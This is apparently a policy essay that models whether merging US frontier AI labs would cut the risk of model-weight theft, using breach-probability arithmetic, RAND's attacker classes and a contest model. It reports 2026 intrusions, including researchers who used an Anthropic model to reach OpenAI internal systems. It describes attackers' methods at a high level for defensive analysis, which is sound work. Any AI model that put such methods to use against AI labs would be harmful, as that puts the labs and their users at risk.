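The opposite error is to count shared suppliers once for each lab, which gives the three labs 1,050 units and makes the merger appear to halve the problem. Shared hosts are easy to miscount this way because a lab's host may also be its competitor. Anthropic has announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns xAI, for more computing capacity. If both labs' models end up in the same buildings, an intruder there could reach both, and counting the labs as fully separate would overstate how much a merger would change.

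## Estimating the chance that at least one project is breached

Here, a breach means the theft of a frontier model's weights unless stated otherwise. The number of ways into a lab does not show how often attackers get through. To estimate that, it helps to assume that the same spies with the same budget would try equally hard under every arrangement, although a merger would probably change their effort.

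### What is known about past thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. It evidently excludes the leaks that RAND counted before mid-2024, presumably because Meta and Mistral had already shared those models with outsiders.

Lab insiders, by contrast, told Harris and Harris during an investigation that ran from 2022 to early 2024 that state hackers were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because it was probably being spied on so thoroughly. The word "probably" suggests that he inferred the spying and had not seen it. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The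 joke and the memo may come from the same circle of colleagues, in which case they are closer to one piece of testimony than two.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence against regular theft of model weights. A Chinese company that had Claude's weights could generate unlimited answers on its own chips and would have little need for thousands of fraudulent accounts. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models and to data that American firms help supply. But an intelligence service might steal weights and never share them with commercial developers. The committee's report also has a classified annex, so its public findings may be incomplete.

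The Office of Senator Banks (2026) reports that nine companies received letters on 30 April 2026 asking whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for reporting detected threats to the government. On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business for data on every known attempt to reach their weights illegally. Alper adds in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of weight theft are known. These requests suggest that even well-placed legislators lacked a full record of such attempts.

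Several intrusions have come to light since the safety report's cut-off date, but nobody has shown that model weights were stolen in the ones at AI labs. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached some internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI told Reuters that this repository does not contain model weights. In late October, another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

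OpenAI also found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers. OpenAI had no indication that he had taken weights or source code, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The charge is unproven, and his lawyer denies any foreign involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

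The closest case to a confirmed theft happened outside the frontier labs. Fireworks AI runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. After two break-ins in October 2026, it acknowledged that intruders had reached some customers' "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The company linked the first break-in to a criminal group, so reaching unfinished models on a hosting company's systems did not require a state. The case is much weaker evidence about a lab that keeps its best weights on a few closely watched machines.

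A clean public record limits the rate of theft only if thefts become public. Suppose that five labs each had weights worth stealing for three years, which makes 15 lab-years. If every theft had come to light, a yearly chance of 18 per cent per lab would leave only about a 5 per cent probability of seeing none (0.82 to the power of 15), so a higher rate would be hard to believe. But if only one theft in four became public, the same reasoning would allow a yearly chance of up to about 72 per cent. Some thefts could well be hidden, because copying a file leaves the original in place and companies have reasons to keep quiet. The figure of 20 per cent a year used below is an illustration, not a measurement, and it fits the record if some thefts were hidden.

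If the insiders are right that theft is routine, the number of labs hardly matters, because a breach is almost certain with one lab or five. The useful question would then be whether a new project could be far more secure than any existing lab. A project that took over the labs' staff and code would also inherit any spies and back doors in them.

### From one lab to several

A group of labs avoids a breach only if every lab in it does. If the labs' chances of a breach are p1, p2 and so on, and the breaches are independent, then

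*chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …*

If each of three labs has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 48.8 per cent. With five labs it is 67.2 per cent. To keep the combined risk at 20 per cent, a mandate would have to hold each lab's risk to about 7.2 per cent with three labs, or about 4.4 per cent with five.

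Real labs are unlikely to be equally secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. If three labs have independent breach risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, the chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 56.8 per cent. This is well above the weakest lab's 40 per cent because the other two add to the risk, although one of Forethought's critics said that the security of several projects depends on the weakest one. The weakest lab is still the best place to spend money. Halving its risk to 20 per cent would cut the joint risk to 42.4 per cent, while making the strongest lab perfectly secure would cut it only to 52 per cent.

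It is tempting to give the merged project the 20 per cent of a single lab and conclude that merging cuts the risk from 48.8 per cent to 20. That would credit the merger with getting rid of two-thirds of the staff. In the earlier invented example, three labs of 100 people had 450 units of exposure between them, and a merged project with the same 300 people had 350. If every unit is equally likely to let an attacker in, the merged project's risk is

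*1 − 0.512^(350/450) = 40.6 per cent,*

where 0.512 is the chance that all three labs escape. A merged project of 1,000 staff, with 1,050 units, would face about 79 per cent. At equal effort by attackers, then, the count of entry points gives merging only a modest advantage, which growth can wipe out. Any large reduction in P has to come from defending each entry point better.

### Causes that labs share

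The formula assumes that breaches at different labs are independent, which is wrong for frontier labs because they share suppliers, cloud hosts and software. A flaw in any of these can expose several labs at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Fireworks's second break-in shows on a small scale how one breach can affect several companies. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that intruders compromised an outside cloud provider on 23 October and used it a day later to reach Fireworks's development machines. The October attacks also affected Fireworks's customers, three of which Inc. Russia lists. Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data. Notion found that the incident affected fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces. At Cursor, which makes coding software, the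 attacker started with an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks and went on to publish a malicious extension. Frontier labs could be exposed in the same way if they shared a cloud host or a contractor that held their keys.

Suppose half of each lab's 20 per cent annual risk comes from a shared cause, so that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an event that breaches all the labs at once. For a lab's total risk to stay at 20 per cent, its chance of a breach by some other route must be about 11.1 per cent, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.2. The chance that at least one of three labs is breached is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.889 × 0.889 × 0.889 = 36.8 per cent.

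| How much of each lab's 20 per cent is shared | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 67.2% |
| Ten points | 36.8% | 50.1% |
| All of it | 20% | 20% |

Reducing the number of labs lowers the risk less when the labs have more in common. If ten percentage points of risk are shared, the same exposure calculation puts the merged project's risk at 31.6 per cent, since it would depend on the same suppliers. Its advantage over three labs shrinks from about eight points to about five.

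Labs' chances of being breached are also correlated because the same spies attack all of them. If those spies are equally likely to be good enough to succeed 5 per cent or 35 per cent of the time, each lab's average risk is still 20 per cent. But the chance that at least one of three labs is breached is the average of 14.3 and 72.5 per cent, or 43.4 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent if the labs' risks were independent.

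Shared causes do not make any individual lab safer. In every version of the example, an average of 0.6 labs out of three are breached each year. But shared causes raise the chance that all three are breached in the same year, from 0.8 per cent when the labs' risks are independent to about 10.1 per cent when ten percentage points of each lab's risk come from a shared cause. The chance of at least one breach is the better measure for theft when the labs have similar models, and the chance that all of them are breached is better for sabotage.

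### Who pays for defence

The estimates so far treat each project's chance of being breached as fixed, but it depends on what labs spend on security. Companies have reason to spend too little. Suppose a security measure costs $30 million a year and lowers the chance of a theft that year by 5 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $200 million in lost business and the country $2 billion. The measure saves the company an expected $10 million a year, so the company doesn't buy it. It saves the country as a whole an expected $100 million a year, so the country would want the company to buy it. These figures are invented, but Gekker and colleagues describe the same difference between harm to a developer's business and the loss of potentially years of national advantage.

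Staff accounts suggest that labs do make this trade. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of The Indian Express's sources. A lab's security spending can therefore rise without a merger, though in this case it rose after OpenAI's own agents had hacked another company.

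The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1983 why spending also depends on how people's efforts combine. In his best-known example, the owners of a circular island each build the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in at the lowest part, so protection depends on the weakest link. In a "best-shot" case, such as several anti-missile batteries firing at one incoming missile, only the most successful effort counts. In the ordinary case, the efforts add up.

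Hal Varian applied these three cases to computer security in 2004. When security depends on everyone's combined effort, the party that gains most from protection relative to its cost does the work and the others rely on it. When security depends on the weakest link, the party that gains least sets the level, and extra effort by anyone else is wasted. Adding parties therefore tends to help in the first case, but it tends to hurt in the second because a larger group is likely to include someone who cares less about protection.

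Frontier labs face three kinds of security problem at once. Keeping similar models from a thief is close to a weakest-link problem, since the thief needs to breach only the least secure lab. Checking the libraries that every lab installs is closer to a best-shot problem, since one team's warning can protect them all. Intelligence on attackers adds up across labs that share it. Merging the labs helps most with the weakest-link problem but may well make the best-shot problem worse, because fewer teams would check the same libraries.

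Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed in 2003 how one party's carelessness can discourage others from protecting themselves. Their main example was airline baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The more airlines fail to screen bags, the less a careful airline gains from screening its own.

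The same reasoning works for labs whose models are roughly equal, if the loss that matters is the lead over China and it can be lost only once. Let L be that loss, p a lab's chance of a theft if it does not protect itself, q the same chance for each unprotected rival, and n the number of labs. Full protection is then worth at most

*p × (1 − q)^(n − 1) × L*

to a lab whose rivals are all unprotected. With p and q at 20 per cent and L at 100 units, it is worth 20 to a single project, 12.8 to one of three labs and 8.2 to one of five. A lab with careless rivals buys less protection because the secret may get out anyway.

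If protection costs 15 units, three labs can settle into either of two stable patterns. When the other two are protected, the third gains 20 by joining them, so all three pay. When neither is protected, it gains only 12.8, so nobody pays. If a government forced one lab to protect itself, protection would be worth 16 to the second lab, which is more than it costs, and the third would then follow. Kunreuther and Heal hoped regulators could exploit this "tipping", but it works only if each lab bears the whole loss. If a lab bears a tenth of it, protection is worth at most 2 units to that lab, so it won't spend 15 whatever its rivals do.

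Merging the labs removes careless rivals, and a mandate with serious inspections makes them careful, but neither automatically makes managers care about the national loss from a breach. A project director racing China could neglect security much as a chief executive does. State ownership at least makes it easier to give the director a different goal, whereas a company under a mandate would still gain by doing the minimum inspectors accept.

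### When identical systems fail together

The economics of weakest links favours bringing every lab up to one standard, but an older argument in computer security warns against making systems too alike. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other specialists argued that the dominance of Microsoft's software had made the world's computers a monoculture, in which a single flaw could bring down a huge number of machines at once. They wanted more variety. The trade association that published the paper represented Microsoft's competitors, though the technical argument doesn't depend on that.

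Pei-yu Chen, Gaurav Kataria and Ramayya Krishnan modelled the idea formally in 2011, treating a company's network as a set of machines that attackers disable and engineers repair. Machines running the same software share its flaws, so they tend to fail together, and the repair queue gets long. A company that considers only the convenience of compatible systems will therefore standardise too much. Using varied software also has drawbacks, and they found it worthwhile only under certain conditions.

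Both works mainly concern outages, so they bear more directly on sabotage than on theft. If three labs hold similar models but use different software, a thief has three sets of flaws to search and needs only one usable flaw. Variety between labs lowers the chance that all fail together but can raise the chance that at least one fails, as in the table above. Requiring every lab to buy the same approved security product would have the reverse effect, so it might help against theft but hurt against sabotage.

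Variety in defences does help against theft when an attacker must get through several in turn. NEAR AI runs AI models inside protected hardware, which is meant to hide customers' data even from the machine's owner. An attacker recently used a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models, to get inside one server and could have read requests as the server processed them. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the hardware protection does not cover flaws in the software running inside it.

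A thief who must get past two independent barriers, with a 20 per cent chance against each, has a 4 per cent chance of success. If both barriers rely on the same component, and flaws in it account for ten percentage points of each barrier's 20 per cent, the chance rises to about 11.1 per cent. Any lab can buy a second, different barrier. A merged project would have more money for one, and more reason to insist on it, since it would have no other lab to fall back on. But it would also save money by merging the labs' security teams and choosing one set of tools, which would remove some of the variety it needs.

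## Estimating how much attackers would spend

How much a second barrier helps depends partly on how much an attacker will spend to get past it. Merging the labs could raise that amount, because a government that believes the single project holds something decisive may commit more people and money to attacking it than it would to attacking any one company.

### Five classes of attacker

In 2024 RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same definitions when they extended the scheme to algorithmic secrets.

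| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with less money but real access | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
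| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe individual operations, and a leading cyber power can run more than 100 at OC4 each year but only a handful at OC5. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation, and its expertise is years ahead of anything public. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what a team of that size could do at once. While its hackers attacked the network, its intelligence officers would recruit staff at every rank, and others would tamper with hardware on its way to the building or measure the facility's power use and radio emissions for clues about the models inside.

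Little public evidence exists of what states spend on cyber operations, but RAND collected some, mostly from press reports and official statements. American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, which fits the figure of more than 100 a year. The Pentagon set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and in 2023 the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on its cyber forces. A single OC5 operation at the billion-dollar ceiling would cost more than that, though China could presumably afford several.

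These budgets also understate the resources a state can use in an operation, because states build tools and networks over decades and reuse them. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by the full cost of developing an attack on it, since a state that already has the tools can spend far less on the next attack.

RAND makes more cautious claims for the matching security levels as they rise. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders, an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts it consulted disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker,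 and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites for running finished models, with devices that let data travel in only one direction. These sites would have limited connectivity, and operators could not freely change their software. Neither document is evidence that any lab has reached SL5.

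Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need SL5 only if keeping out top-priority state operations were critical. (The article first reported him as saying that any such project would need SL5, and later corrected this.) The critics' argument applies if China now runs standard operations against five labs and a merger would persuade it to mount a top-priority one. The merged project would then need SL5 where the labs needed SL4. If the labs already face top-priority operations, a merger cannot push China into a higher class of operation, because that is already the highest class.

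### A simple contest

A simple model can show how large a change in effort would have to be. Suppose an attacker spends *a* on breaking into a lab that spends *d* on defence, and succeeds with chance *a/(a + d)*. An attacker who spends as much as the lab has a 50 per cent chance, and one who spends three times as much has a 75 per cent chance. Economists use this formula for many kinds of conflict because it is simple, but it is not based on data about AI labs.

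Let V be the prize, meaning what a successful theft is worth to the attacker. His expected profit is

*V × a/(a + d) − a.*

Each extra unit of spending raises his chance by *d/(a + d)²*, which shrinks as he spends more. He stops when the next unit would bring in exactly one unit of expected prize, so *V × d/(a + d)² = 1*. He therefore spends *√(V × d) − d*, and his chance of success is

*1 − √(d/V).*

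If the lab spends as much on defence as the prize is worth, or more, he does not attack at all.

Now suppose there are N labs with near-identical secrets, so that a second theft adds nothing to the first. For any total budget, the attacker does best by spending the same amount *a* on each lab, because an even split gives the lowest chance that every lab holds out. That chance is *(d/(a + d))^N*. He stops when *(a + d)^(N+1) = V × d^N*, and his chance of breaching at least one lab is

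*1 − (d/V)^(N/(N+1)).*

In this invented example, three labs each spend 25 on defence, and the prize is worth 100. The merged project pools their budgets and spends 75.

| Arrangement | Prize | What the attacker spends | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, 25 each | 100 | 31 | 64.6% |
| Merged project, 75 | 100 | 12 | 13.4% |
| Merged project, 75 | 300 | 75 | 50% |
| Merged project, 75 | 600 | 137 | 64.6% |

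For the same prize, the merged project is much safer and attracts less than half the spending, because a strong defence makes the attack a worse investment. If the prize triples, the attacker spends more than six times as much and has an even chance of stealing the weights. The critics are right that a more valuable target draws heavier attacks, but in this example the prize must reach six times a single lab's before the merged project is as likely to lose its weights as the three labs are. The break-even prize is lower if the comparison is expected loss, because each theft from the more valuable project does more harm.

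Most of the merger's advantage comes from pooling the labs' defence spending. A merged project that spent only 25 would face a 50 per cent chance of a breach at the original prize, so having one target instead of three accounts for about 15 points of the 51-point fall. The break-even prize also falls as the project spends less, to four times a single lab's at 50 and twice at 25. A government that merged the labs to save money on security would lose most of the benefit.

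### What the result depends on

The model assumes a single attacker who cares only about expected profit, sees each lab's defences before choosing his budget, and can raise any sum. A unit of money buys as much attack as defence, and attempts on different labs succeed or fail independently. The defenders finish their work before he starts and do not respond to the attack. His only cost is money, so the model leaves out the risk of retaliation. The table changes some of these assumptions one at a time, with the prize at 100 unless otherwise stated.

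| Change to the example | Three labs | Merged project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 13.4% |
| A mandate raises each lab's defence to 75 | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| Each lab's secrets are different and worth 100 on their own, so the merged prize is 300 | 87.5% | 50% |
| The attack comes when the merged project has built half its defences | 64.6% | 38.8% |
| The attacker can spend no more than 20 in total | 50.8% | 13.4% |

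The mandate does nearly as well as the merger, but it takes 225 units of defence instead of 75. Compared with labs this well defended, the merged project keeps its small advantage only if its prize is no more than about 15 per cent larger than theirs. The sixfold margin in the first example comes from comparing the merged project with poorly defended labs, and it mostly disappears if the government would otherwise have secured them properly.

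If the labs have entirely different secrets, the attacker spends 75 whether or not they merge, and on average he gets half of everything. Merging raises the chance that he gets everything from one in eight to one in two, but if the three labs stay separate, at least one of them will very probably lose its secrets. Real labs presumably lie between the two extremes, with similar models and a few methods that only one lab knows.

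Compartmentation can reduce the danger of losing everything at once. Suppose the merged project's secrets are worth 300 and it divides them into two halves that are worthless apart, with 37.5 units of defence around each. The thief now has to steal both, and his best plan is to spend 37.5 on each half. That gives him a 25 per cent chance of getting both, compared with 50 per cent without the division, and an expected profit of zero, so any additional cost would put him off. Compartmentation works better for methods than for weights, which have to be whole when the model runs. It also restricts researchers. At their highest level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let nobody work in more than one of the top compartments. They note that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas, and combining ideas is much of the reason for pooling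 the labs.

### If the attacker's budget is fixed

A cap on spending weakens the critics' argument more than any other change. If the attacker has a fixed sum B and spends all of it, the merged project escapes with probability 75/(75 + B). The probability that all three labs escape is the cube of that, which is always smaller. With a cap of 20, the merged project's risk cannot exceed about 21 per cent however valuable its secrets become, while the chance that at least one of the three labs is successfully attacked is 50.8 per cent. More valuable secrets raise the risk only if the attacker can find more money and people to pursue them.

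RAND's classes suggest how much more a state might spend. Let one unit be $10 million, so that each lab spends a hypothetical $250 million on defence. If an attacker runs one OC4 operation against each of the three labs, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a single OC4 operation against the merged project. If the merger provokes an OC5 operation at the full billion dollars, the chance rises to 57 per cent. Critics fear this increase, but it makes the merged project the riskier option only if the separate labs would not face the larger operation. If the same billion went into attacking the three labs instead, the chance of at least one success would be 92 per cent.

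China would also have to value the merged project's secrets at about $4.1 billion for the billion-dollar operation to be its best choice. That isn't implausible for a state that considers AI decisive.

### What research on defending targets adds

Economists and political scientists studied similar problems after the attacks of September 2001, when governments had to divide limited budgets among many possible targets. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who guards several places against an attacker who picks one. In the model, the defender does better when one authority allocates the resources than when each place is defended separately. The defender sometimes does best by leaving a place unguarded, or even by refusing a free improvement at one site, because strengthening it may send the attacker to a site where an attack would do more harm.

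Supporters of consolidation could cite that result, but it concerns who controls the security budget, and the number of targets stays the same. The result would apply equally to a government agency that decided how to protect five separate labs. The agency would, for example, spend more on the lab with the newest model and less on one whose best model is a year old. The labs have no reason to arrange this among themselves.

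Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes spending that protects one site from spending on borders, intelligence or counterterrorism, which can protect every site. Catching a foreign spy network before it reaches any lab is similar to the second kind. Suppose a government spends 25 units on counterintelligence, and this adds 25 to the defence of every lab. The three labs' risk falls from 64.6 to 40.5 per cent. Buying the same protection separately for each lab would take 75 units. For the merged project, the same 25 units bring its defence to 100, equal to the prize, and the attacker gives up. Shared protection therefore narrows the cost advantage of merging without removing it.

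Bier and colleagues also found that the defender prefers to make its allocation public. The same holds in the contest formula, since an attacker cannot be discouraged by a defence he doesn't know about. But visible spending can also help the attacker. In Powell (2007), *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, only the defender knows which sites are weak, but the attacker sees where the money goes before he strikes. Extra spending strengthens a weak site but may also reveal its weakness. Hadshar has a similar worry about a national project, except that the merger would reveal how valuable the target is.

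### Whether a merger would make China try harder

Hadshar thought Chinese leaders would read a merger as a sign that the United States is out to dominate, and would therefore start trying to steal the weights sooner and invest more in doing so. Another defender of her position went further, arguing that Washington's decision to centralise would by itself make China try much harder to steal the weights than if private companies had built equally capable models.

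Shah had argued that equal capability gives thieves an equal incentive, but he saw two ways to defend Forethought's claim. China might take the American decision as better evidence of AI's importance than its own observation of the models, or it might want to compete for its own sake. He thought this was plausible, but neither motive seemed to him to be rational self-interest, so he suggested replacing "incentive" with "motivation". Forethought made the change.

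He may have conceded too little on the first point. American officials see test results and research plans that China does not, so their willingness to spend enormous sums is evidence about what is coming, and a rational rival would take it into account. In the contest, V is the attacker's own estimate of the prize, so news can raise V even if the model has not changed.

The result depends largely on how much China's estimate of the prize would rise. In the worked example, the signal would have to multiply that estimate by six to cancel the benefit of pooled defences. If China attacked early, a much smaller increase would be enough. If the signal only tripled the estimate, but China attacked when the project had built half its defences, the chance of a breach would be 64.6 per cent, the same as for the three separate labs. Hadshar's claims that China would try harder and that it would try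 sooner are therefore much stronger together than alone. A government could weaken the second claim by building the defences before it announced the merger, although preparations on that scale would be hard to hide.

The signal from a merger would also probably be weaker now than when Hadshar made the argument. Since then, the president has created a "Super Intelligence Force", and American intelligence agencies have publicly accused Chinese companies of copying models on an industrial scale. Chinese leaders therefore already have good reason to think Washington takes AI seriously. A merger would still be some evidence of this, because it takes far more commitment than a speech. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would think nearly any effort justified to get into an American national project, but it also says that today's leading companies face the same challenge because they have declared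 that they are building AGI. If China believes them, much of the extra effort may already be under way.

### Why a merger might stop weaker thieves and not China

One commenter questioned Forethought's inference that merging would stop weaker thieves more than it stops China. He pointed out that stronger defences raise the cost of theft for China as well, so China should also become less inclined to steal. Hadshar agreed that this holds if nothing else changes, but gave three reasons why China might still be different. China is more competent than other thieves, so the same added difficulty discourages it less. It also has more to gain to begin with. Finally, a merger might intensify the race and reduce China's chance of reaching AGI first by its own work, which would make stealing more attractive.

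The contest model supports most of this. A thief who values the prize at 60 has a 48 per cent chance of robbing one of the three labs, but he stays away from the merged project because it spends more on defence than the prize is worth to him. A thief who values the prize at 1,000, as a state might, would succeed against the labs 94 per cent of the time and against the merged project 73 per cent of the time. Greater competence has the same effect in the formula as a larger prize, because each unit of the thief's spending is more effective.

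Hadshar's first two reasons explain why merging helps less against China, but they can't make it harmful. Merging still cuts the state's chance of success from 94 to 73 per cent. Only her third reason, that merging would make theft more attractive, could reverse the result, and for a state that already values the prize so highly, merging would have to raise that value about nineteenfold. Since the state would still succeed most of the time, the reduction may not be worth the upheaval of a merger to someone mainly worried about China, but someone worried about terrorists or criminal gangs would value the same merger highly.

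### What cheap AI-run attacks change

AI may make the weaker thieves more capable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP that proposes a national effort to reach that level, predicts that AI models will strengthen adversaries with few resources. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, reported rapid growth during 2026 in the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete on their own. Such tests do not measure how models perform against a defender whose staff are watching the network. But the three Hacktron researchers who reached OpenAI's main code repository in July had help from an Anthropic model, and a team of three is much closer to OC2 than to a state operation.

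If attackers' costs fall and defenders' costs do not, the effect is the same as a larger prize, because attackers can do more with each dollar.

| Cost of an attack | Three labs | Merged project |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.6% | 13.4% |
| Half | 79.0% | 38.8% |
| One tenth | 93.7% | 72.6% |

The merged project remains safer in every row, but its lead shrinks from 51 points to 21. The thief who valued the prize at 60 and stayed away from the merged project now attacks it, and he succeeds 65 per cent of the time when attacks cost a tenth of what they did. Forethought's strongest security argument for merging is that it keeps the models from thieves weaker than China, and this argument loses force fastest as attacks get cheaper. Defenders can use AI too, and if their work gets cheaper at the same rate, none of these figures changes. Nobody yet knows which side will gain more, or whether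 a large state project would adopt new defensive tools faster than a company would.

Cheap labour also raises the number of serious operations a state can run. RAND says that even the most advanced states carry out top-priority operations infrequently. These operations depend on about 1,000 people with rare skills, so today a state has to choose its targets. If AI agents could do much of that work, a state might no longer have to choose between targets, and having several labs would no longer divide its effort.

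The contest formula can account for this if the same spending counts against every lab at once, as it would if one set of tools worked on all of them. The attacker then spends about 22 units instead of 31, and his chance of breaching at least one of the three labs rises from 64.6 to as much as 84.5 per cent. That chance would be lower if a tool that failed at one lab usually failed at the others. If an attack always breached either all three labs or none, they would be no harder to rob than one lab with 25 units of defence, and the attacker's chance would be 50 per cent. His chance against the merged project is 13.4 per cent, lower than either figure, if its prize is the same.

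The formula leaves out a risk that attackers take when they target every lab at once. RAND notes that each use of an unknown software flaw risks exposing it, and a state may be saving the flaw for other operations. Separate labs also offer more chances to catch an attack than a merged project would, and one lab's warning could get the flaw fixed before the intruders reach the others.

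## Estimating what one theft would cost

The contest formula took the value of the prize as given, but comparing P × C also requires a figure for C, the harm a breach would do. C is easier to estimate in months than in money, because nobody can put a price on being ahead of a rival state. The lead is the number of months a rival would need to match the best model by its own work, and the harm from a theft is the number of those months it takes away. People usually measure what Soviet spies gained at Los Alamos the same way, as time saved on the first Soviet bomb.

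This unit works for a race between states. A criminal gang that copies a model isn't trying to build the next one, so the spread of models to criminals needs a separate estimate.

### How long the lead is

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, reported that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score. That gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

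Other estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are both smaller and larger. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the gap had closed. British and American government testers then tried the model on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The American testers had earlier put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and claimed that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the American agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a fairly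 steady gap.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. From mid-2024 onwards, the results were almost the same when only Chinese open models were included. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide, although they may overstate the gap if the outside companies that host the open models for testing run them badly. A lead of 6.5 months is therefore a reasonable central figure, and anything from 4 to 10 is defensible.

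All these figures give the age of the American model that today's best Chinese model matches. A thief's gain depends instead on how long he would have needed to match today's best American model without the theft, which has to be forecast. The two times are equal only while the lag stays constant. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists talent and the speed-up from new AI among the things that such a forecast involves.

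80,000 Hours reports that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and that the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models. If China had to rely on its own work, without access to American models, it might therefore trail by twice as much as it does now.

### What a thief gains and what he still lacks

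The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a stolen model falls behind the frontier by a little over a point a month. If a rival 6.5 months behind steals the best model, it closes the whole gap on the first day. But its own researchers keep working, and after 6.5 months their models are as good as the stolen one, which is then of no further use to the rival. The rival's advantage from the theft shrinks steadily from 6.5 months to zero, so it averages about 3.25 months over that period.

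That calculation assumes the stolen model does not speed up the thief's own research. But it could write code for his engineers and produce unlimited training data. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) described the boost that the best models give AI research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and predicted that this would change within a few years. As the boost grows, stolen weights will lose their value more slowly.

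Algorithmic secrets stay useful longer than any one model, and figures from 80,000 Hours give a rough way to estimate their value in months. The United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, which is four doublings, and the expected lag from that disadvantage is 13 months. If every doubling counts equally, each is worth about 3.25 months. IFP's estimate is consistent with this, since IFP compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, or two doublings. The two estimates may share a method, though, so their agreement is weak evidence. By this rule, a stolen method that lets the thief train an equally good model with half the chips is worth about 3.25 months of lead.

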